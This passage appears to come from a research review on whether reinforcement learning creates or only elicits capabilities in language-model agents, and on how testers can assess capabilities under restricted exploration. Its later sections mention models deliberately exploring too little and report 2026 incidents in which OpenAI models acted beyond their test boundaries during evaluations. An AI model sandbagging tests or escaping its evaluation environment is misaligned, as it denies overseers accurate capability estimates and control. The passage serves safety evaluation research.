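| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
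| Two searches, the second depending on the first | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that training expanded the boundary on the two-step questions in the last row. Their evidence is that the base model scored slightly higher with one attempt (36.3% against 33.5%), but the trained model scored higher with more attempts. Yue and colleagues found the opposite pattern.

But six changed questions are too few to rule out chance. If training had no effect, each change would be as likely to be a gain as a loss. Six coin flips split at least as unevenly as 5 to 1 in 14 of 64 possible outcomes, so the exact two-sided p-value is about 0.22. Changes of this kind can also occur without training. If a model solves a question 1% of the time, there is about a 50% chance that it will solve the question at least once in one test of 64 attempts and never in another.

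Combining both kinds of search question gives 10 gains and 2 losses, with a p-value of about 0.04. This is somewhat stronger evidence that training helped with searching, although nobody planned the combination in advance. The combined result doesn't support the claim that two-step questions are special, since the gains and losses were the same for both kinds. Many of the two-step questions may not have needed two steps, because the base model solved 67 of them with at most one search.

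The same study trained a copy of the model to imitate expert solutions to the same 200 questions. On the two-step questions, the model trained by reinforcement learning solved nine that the copy could not, and the copy solved one that the other model could not (p ≈ 0.02). Because this comparison is between two trained models, each from a single run, it doesn't establish that either went beyond the base model.

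In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that trained agents stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts grew. They used four benchmarks, including programming, database queries and a small grid world. When agents had eight attempts but few turns in each, the lead shrank, and on some tasks the base models did better.

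This may be because training mainly taught the agents to recover from mistakes. Zhu and colleagues put the base and trained versions of a model in the same situations and compared their next actions. The trained version did better in only 42.8% of situations in the grid world and 46.8% in programming. Right after a deliberately inserted error, these figures rose to 65.7% and 67.3%. When both versions continued from such an error in the grid world, the trained version reached the goal 51.3% of the time and the base version 38.6%. An agent that is good at recovering needs enough turns to do so, so a short test could miss most of what it has learned.

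### An interrupted test of a novelty bonus

Zhai and colleagues also trained a version of their agent with a novelty bonus. An attempt earned an extra 0.1 if it retrieved a set of articles that no other attempt in the current batch had retrieved. On the two-step questions, this agent gained four and lost three, for a net gain of one. The agent without the bonus had a net gain of four.

A memory conflict on the shared computers stopped the bonus run after 700 of its 1,000 steps. At that point, the agent with the bonus solved 78 of the 100 questions. The agent without it also solved 78 after 850 steps and reached 81 only at the end, so the bonus agent might have caught up in the 300 steps it missed. There was only one run of each kind, and a difference of three questions could easily be chance, so the comparison can't show whether the bonus helped, hurt or had no effect. The bonus may also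 have had little variety left to add, since the base model already tried about 40 different search sequences in 64 attempts at a question.

Even a completed run would have measured only the agent trained with that bonus. A high score would not mean that the agent could solve the same questions without the bonus, and a low score could mean that the bonus had drawn the agent towards unusual articles instead of useful ones. Researchers need matched runs with and without the bonus to learn what it does, and they also need to try other training methods to learn what the model can do.

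### Bringing out a capability or creating one

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, propose a way to describe the disagreement. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so in principle it can already write any answer. Li and Liu therefore focus on the behaviours it can produce in practice with limited sampling and computation, which they call its *accessible support*. In their terms, training brings out a capability when it makes behaviours within this set more frequent, and creates one when it enlarges the set.

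The method of training doesn't settle which of these has happened. With the usual penalty for moving away from the base model $p_0$, the best policy is in theory

$$q(y \mid x) \propto p_0(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $R$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reward of 1 for correct answers, training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 22,000. A success rate of 0.1% becomes 96%, but a rate of one in a million becomes only about 2%. In practice, the model might never write a correct answer in the second case, and then it would learn nothing. Supervised training, in contrast, can supply solutions that the model would hardly ever write. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on a stronger model's reasoning stayed well above its base model at every number of attempts they tested.

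The solutions a model can reach depend on its budget, so the same result can count as either bringing out an existing capability or creating a new one. Suppose training raises the success rate on a problem from 0.5% to 50%. With 64 attempts, the base model would have a 73% chance of failing every time, so the capability would usually look new. With 1,000 attempts, the base model would almost certainly succeed at least once, and the capability would appear to predate training. Claims about the capability boundary should therefore include the number of attempts and the other limits of the test.

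The training budget also matters. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) built a game to test when a model will learn a rare action. The player faces a locked chest with a key and a hammer. On most chests the key works four times out of five, but on some only the hammer works. After the key fails twice, the player does better to switch to the hammer. The researchers trained small models on 9 million example games and varied how often the examples showed this switch. When it appeared in 1 of 232 relevant decisions or fewer, reinforcement learning did not teach it in any of the 90 runs.

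The best predictor of success was the expected number of GRPO groups containing at least one attempt that switched and won:

$$E = \sum_{\text{groups}} \left(1 - (1-p)^G\right)$$

Here $p$ is the base model's chance of switching and winning on that group's problem, and $G$ is the number of attempts in the group. With about 10 such groups, one run in ten learned to switch. Half did with 35 groups, and nine in ten did with 80. With four to eight times the budget, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that no run had learned before, almost exactly as predicted, so the earlier runs had failed only because their budget was too small.

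More attempts per problem did not always help. With the total number of attempts fixed, nine of ten runs learned the switch with groups of 4 or 16 attempts per problem, but only one of ten did with groups of 256, because a second success in a group adds little. The threshold of 35 is unlikely to carry over directly to larger models, because it changed with the learning rate and model size, and the largest model had only 85 million parameters.

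A different reward can also change what a model learns. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter model produced a target behaviour about 0.5% of the time. Training with a sparse reward failed, while a dense and accurate reward raised the rate to nearly 50%. The dense rewards in the star-graph experiment didn't help because they depended on successful completions, and there were none.

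All these estimates of what a model could learn assume that it keeps trying the relevant actions at its usual rate. *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, raises the possibility of a model deliberately exploring too little. If that happened, a test after training would underestimate the model's capabilities.

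## Can capabilities be assessed when exploration is restricted?

An agent may also explore too little because its testers don't allow more. With *unrestricted exploration*, an agent can take any action in the real environment for as long as it needs to learn. Testers rarely allow all of this because a robot can break, a self-driving car can hit someone, and a language-model agent with internet access can affect people who never agreed to take part in a test. They therefore end the test early, forbid some actions or replace the real environment with a copy. Ending the test early limits the number of attempts, so an agent that fails might have succeeded with more. Allowing more attempts doesn't make up for forbidding an action or using an inaccurate copy.

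### Two environments that look the same

Suppose the corridor has a hatch at position 10, and the testers forbid the agent to open it. In environment A, there is a blank wall behind the hatch. In environment B, it leads to a workshop where an agent could learn to pick locks. The two are otherwise identical, so an agent that never opens the hatch has the same experience in both. For every policy $\pi$ that avoids the forbidden action, each trajectory $\tau$ has the same probability:

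$$P_A^\pi(\tau) = P_B^\pi(\tau)$$

A tester now studies the agent's trajectories and has to say whether it could learn to pick locks if it were free to explore. The right answer is no in A and yes in B. But the trajectories are equally likely in both, so the tester says yes with the same probability $y$ in both. The chance of a mistake is $y$ in A and $1-y$ in B. These add up to 1, so in at least one of the environments the tester is wrong at least half the time. A million more episodes or a cleverer analysis of them would not help. (The agent that skipped the inspection of the alarm machine had an error of 1/2 for much the same reason.)

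This argument covers only what the agent's experience in the test can show. A tester with the building plans knows what is behind the hatch, and a language model may have read about it. The missing information also doesn't matter if a company deploys the agent under exactly the restrictions of the test, because the agent will never be able to open the hatch.

In *LLM Capability Limits*, Liu (2026) treats permissions as part of the system under test. A language model's information, tools and permissions determine which decision rules it could ever carry out, and its budget determines which of these it can carry out in practice. More reasoning helps only with the budget limit. Liu proved that if two situations look identical to the model, occur equally often and require opposite answers, no amount of reasoning can raise its average accuracy above 1/2, though one new piece of information might.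 On this view, an agent that gains a tool after the test is a different system, even if its network is unchanged.

Testers who can't let an agent explore part of its environment need another source of information about that part, and their conclusions depend on how good that source is.

### Simulators and sandboxes

A *simulator* is a program that imitates the environment. A *sandbox* is an isolated computer system where an agent can run real software without affecting anything outside it. Both let the agent try actions that would be dangerous elsewhere, but the results apply to the real environment only if the simulator or sandbox responds the same way.

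Small errors in a copy accumulate. If the designers of a simulated corridor reproduce the correct direction at each position with probability 99%, a route that works in the simulator has an 82% chance of working in the real corridor. With 50 positions, the chance would be 61%. More generally, if each step in the copy differs from the real one with probability at most $\varepsilon$, a policy's success rates in the two can differ by at most $H\varepsilon$ over $H$ steps. With an error of 1% per step, this limit reaches 100% at 100 steps, so it is uninformative for tasks of that length or longer.

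The hatch is a harder case because designers who don't know what is behind it have to guess. A simulator with a blank wall would hide a skill that the agent could learn in environment B, while one with a workshop would suggest a skill that it could never learn in environment A. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) points out that complex environments rarely match a simulator's assumptions exactly, which is one reason to let agents learn in the real world despite the risk. Sandboxes can be more accurate for software because they can run the same programs as the real system, but they still leave out the people and organizations that would respond to the agent's actions.

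### Records of what others did

Testers may also have records from someone who was allowed to take the forbidden action. *Off-policy evaluation* uses data that one policy, $\mu$, collected to estimate how well another policy, $\pi$, would do. The standard method, *importance sampling*, gives more weight to actions that $\pi$ would take more often than $\mu$ did. For $n$ separate choices with rewards $r_i$, the estimate is

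$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(a_i \mid s_i)}{\mu(a_i \mid s_i)}\, r_i$$

Suppose the old policy took action 1 with probability 0.9 and action 2 with probability 0.1. Its log of 100 choices contains 45 successes in 90 tries of action 1 and 8 successes in 10 tries of action 2. We can use this log to estimate the success rate of a new policy that takes each action half the time. We weight each success by the new policy's probability of taking that action divided by the old policy's. The 45 successes with action 1 each get a weight of 0.5/0.9 and contribute 25 in total. The 8 successes with action 2 each get a weight of 0.5/0.1 and contribute 40. The estimate is 65/100, or 0.65, which is the average of the two actions' success rates.

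Now suppose the old policy always took action 1 and succeeded 50 times in 100. The same calculation gives 0.25, but this treats action 2 as worth 0 because the log contains no examples of it. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, we can conclude only that the new policy would earn between about 0.25 and 0.75.

Long sequences make the estimate unreliable even when the log could contain every action. The weight of a trajectory is the product of the ratios at all its steps. If we use a coin-flipping agent's log to evaluate a policy that always makes the correct choice in the corridor, a successful episode has a weight of $2^{20}$, or about a million. The policy's true value is 1, but a log of 10,000 episodes has a 99% chance of containing no success, which gives an estimate of 0. If it contains one, the estimate is about 105. The estimates are correct on average over many logs, but almost no single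 log gives a useful estimate.

Another approach is to build a model of the environment from the log and plan with it. This avoids the huge weights, but the log must still cover the relevant actions. Jin and colleagues note that earlier work on planning from stored data assumed good coverage and gave little guidance on how to get it. Their reward-free algorithm has to try every action, so if testers forbid one, the guarantee no longer applies to policies that use that action.

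### Demonstrations in place of search

Someone who already knows a solution can show it to the agent. In the corridor, one demonstration of 20 correct choices can replace about a million episodes of random search. For a dangerous task, an authorized expert could record a solution under supervision. Testers could then fine-tune the agent on the recording and check in a sandbox whether it can repeat the solution and adapt it to small changes.

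Showing the agent a solution tests whether it can carry one out, not whether it could find one. That may be the right test if the concern is that a user will supply the instructions anyway. But if the agent succeeds only after fine-tuning, the demonstrations may have given it the skill. Failure is also hard to interpret. When Qu and colleagues trained a model to copy full human solutions, it learned less than when they gave it only the openings of those solutions, so an agent that can't imitate a solution might still learn the task in another way.

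Demonstrations also can't cover solutions that nobody knows. In the corridor with a fork, an expert who has only ever used the left passage can't show what lies at the end of the right one. This is a serious gap for safety testing because unexpected solutions are among the things testers most need to find.

### Exploring within a limit

Instead of forbidding particular actions, a designer can limit the total harm. The agent receives a *cost* as well as a reward, for example 1 for each collision, and solves a constrained problem:

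$$\max_\pi\; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

Here $J_R$ is the expected return, $J_C$ is the expected total cost and $d$ is the limit on that cost. OpenAI's Safety Gym, released in 2019, made this a standard test for simulated robots, which have to reach goals while avoiding hazards. A newer benchmark, *CRAX* (2026), has five kinds of constraint, which assign costs to hitting obstacles or entering hazardous areas, moving too fast, rising too high, touching the ground with the wrong limb, or leaving the permitted region. Designers can tighten or loosen the limit to see how performance changes.

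A limit on expected cost still permits rare disasters. With $d = 0.1$, a policy that causes ten collisions in one episode out of every 100 and none in the others meets the limit. The limit applies to the policy the agent should end up with, and As and colleagues note that many methods for this problem don't enforce it during learning.

In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) identify one reason why agents exceed the limit while they learn. An agent that tries to reduce its cost picks the action with the lowest estimated cost, and that estimate is often too low. Suppose two actions each have a true cost of 1, and each estimate is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. The lower estimate is 0.5 three-quarters of the time and averages 0.75, so the agent underestimates the cost by 25% on average. Gao and colleagues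 compared the estimates of two existing methods with average costs over 1,000 episodes and found that the estimates were consistently too low.

Their remedy, MICE, reverses the idea of a novelty bonus. The agent keeps a memory of states where it has incurred a cost, and adds an *intrinsic cost* to states that resemble them:

$$c = \sqrt{\sum_i \frac{\xi}{l_i^2 + \xi}}$$

The sum runs over the most similar states in memory, $l_i$ is the distance to each of them in a compressed description, and $\xi$ is 0.001. Before rescaling, a single remembered state adds a cost of 1 if the agent returns to exactly that state, 0.30 at a distance of 0.1 and 0.03 at a distance of 1. Gao and colleagues report far fewer violations than earlier methods, with similar rewards. But the memory contains only dangers that the agent has already met, so this method can't prevent the first accident of each kind.

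ActSafe, the method of As and colleagues, tries to avoid even that one. The agent starts with at least one policy that it knows to be safe, perhaps from a simulator or demonstrations. It keeps a range of plausible models of the environment and judges each policy by the highest cost that any of them predicts. A new policy counts as safe if it is close enough to an existing safe one:

$$\text{worst plausible cost of the known policy} + \text{most that the difference could add} \le d$$

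If the limit is 1 and the known policy's worst plausible cost is 0.6, a different policy may add at most 0.4. Once more data has reduced the worst plausible cost to 0.3, the agent can also try policies that could add up to 0.7. The agent therefore first chooses safe policies that lead to states where its models are most uncertain, and pursues the task's reward only later. As and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, the agent is very likely to stay within the limit throughout and to find a nearly optimal policy after a finite number of episodes. A practical version had significantly fewer violations on Safety Gym than earlier methods.

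One of these assumptions is that similar actions have similar effects, which lets the agent learn about actions it hasn't tried. For example, if a robot has walked safely at 1 metre per second, it has some evidence about walking at 1.1. The assumption is much less plausible for actions like opening a hatch or sending an email, which can't be tried in a weaker form first. Without it, the agent again can't tell the two environments apart.

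A simpler protection is a *safety filter*, which replaces an unsafe action just before the agent carries it out. According to As and colleagues, filters can make exploration arbitrarily bad. In the corridor, a filter that wrongly blocked the correct direction at position 7 would keep the agent from ever reaching position 8, however well it learned.

### What does a novelty bonus do under restrictions?

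A novelty bonus can help the agent cover the permitted region in fewer steps. It also draws the agent towards unfamiliar actions, and harmful actions tend to stay unfamiliar because the agent has avoided them.

A penalty may not be enough to prevent this. Suppose an action gives a bonus of $\beta/\sqrt{N}$ on the $N$th try and carries a fixed penalty $c$. Taking it again is worthwhile as long as

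$$N < (\beta/c)^2$$

With $\beta = 1$ and $c = 0.1$, the agent takes the harmful action about 100 times before the penalty outweighs the bonus. To prevent even the first try, the penalty must be larger than the largest bonus. Under UCB1, a lever's bonus grows without limit while the agent leaves it unpulled, so no fixed penalty can deter the agent forever.

Designers can remove harmful actions from the agent's options if they can list them. This is feasible for a robot with a few controls but difficult for a language model that can type any command. ActSafe gives its intrinsic reward only within the safe set, so this bonus can't outweigh the safety limit. If designers later lift either kind of restriction, the forbidden actions will have a count of zero and the largest bonus, so an agent still learning from the bonus will be drawn to them.

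To find out whether the benefit outweighs the risk, researchers would have to measure state coverage and violations in the same runs, with and without the bonus. The headline results for ActSafe and MICE cover rewards and violations. Fewer violations at the same reward are a good sign, but they don't show how much of the permitted region the agent explored. The comparisons also don't isolate the effect of the bonus, because the methods also differ in how they keep the agent safe.

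### When testers loosen the restrictions

Testers who want to know the most an agent can do have a reason to remove restrictions, but removing them also removes protection. In July 2026, OpenAI models acted on computer systems outside the test during a capability evaluation. OpenAI had disabled some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' true capabilities. In August, OpenAI (2026) described separate tests by two outside organizations in which its models had also gone beyond the intended boundaries. One of them, the UK's AI Security Institute, had allowed internet access to make the conditions more realistic.

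OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the response was very expensive and delayed research, including a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning. Monitoring alone adds about 20% to the monitored models' computation.

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now trains its most capable models without live internet access. It also monitors them and has teams of its strongest models try to break out, because the July incident showed that isolation alone was not reliable enough. The replacement for live access is an "offline world" of stored web pages, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. OpenAI says live access is unnecessary for training and most evaluation, though IANS's *Rogue AI threat* reports that the company considers it useful for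 teaching models to browse. Anthropic has also turned off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*.

Stored web pages are probably enough to test whether a model can find and combine published facts, and restricting exploration has little effect on tests of mathematics or self-contained programming. It limits tests more when the skill depends on how the world responds. Suppose two shops have identical web pages, but one refunds anyone who asks and the other refuses. An agent that can only read stored copies of the pages can't tell the shops apart, so testers can't observe whether it would discover the one that gives refunds and learn to use it.

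For the same reason, tests on stored pages can't show how an agent deals with a website that has changed since it was copied, or what the agent learns from weeks of contact with real people. They also can't directly show whether the agent respects its limits when its actions have real effects. Simulated websites and people can fill some of these gaps if they respond realistically. It is not yet clear how well an offline environment prepares models for the live internet, as UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet* notes, citing TechCrunch.

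Some of the missing evidence can come later, from people using the model. OpenAI lets its employees use a model for practical work before releasing it more widely, and monitors all internal use that involves tools. But employees mostly give the model ordinary tasks, so their use is a better test of how it usually behaves than of the most it could do.

### Lower and upper bounds

A restricted test can establish a lower bound on an agent's capability. If the agent solves a problem in the real environment without using forbidden actions, it could also solve it with the restrictions lifted, because the same actions would still be available. Success in a simulator or sandbox gives such a bound only if it matches the real environment in the respects that mattered for the solution. The bound doesn't predict what the agent will do when the restrictions are lifted. Liu gives an example in which a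 system gets more information but does worse with the same budget, because it can't yet use the information well.

Safety decisions often need an upper bound on a model's capabilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine companies whose policies include capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability that call for stronger safeguards. To conclude that a model is below a threshold, a company has to show what the model can't do.

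Restricted tests can contribute to such a conclusion if something else is known about the forbidden actions. Let $V_{\text{res}}$ be the best success rate that any policy can achieve under the restrictions, and $V_{\text{free}}$ the best without them. Let $q$ be the probability that the best unrestricted policy takes a forbidden action during an episode. Then

$$V_{\text{res}} \le V_{\text{free}} \le V_{\text{res}} + q$$

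The upper limit holds because an agent could follow the unrestricted policy and give up whenever that policy called for a forbidden action. It would lose only the episodes in which this happened. If $V_{\text{res}}$ is 30% and $q$ is 5%, no unrestricted policy can succeed more than 35% of the time. But if every good solution goes through the hatch, $q$ is 1 and the limit is useless. The test can't measure $q$, so the tester has to justify its value from other knowledge, such as the building plans.

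The tester also needs to know $V_{\text{res}}$, but a test measures only what one agent achieved. An agent that searched badly, ran out of time or held back on purpose could score well below the best possible result. *CRAX* makes a similar point about its robots, which can often earn more reward within the same safety limit by using a more refined strategy. A low score under restrictions therefore doesn't show that the restrictions caused it.

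Even with perfect elicitation, a finite test can't show how a system will behave across an open-ended range of tasks. Liu studied a simple case in which a system makes a yes-or-no choice on each task and a tester tries to estimate its probability of saying yes. For untested tasks, the guess with the smallest worst-case error is 50%, which may be wrong by 50 percentage points. If the 1,000 most common tasks account for 90% of use, testing all of them leaves a worst-case average error of 5 points. If no task comes up twice, the worst-case error stays at 50 points however many tasks the tester tries, unless the tester can assume that similar tasks lead to similar choices.
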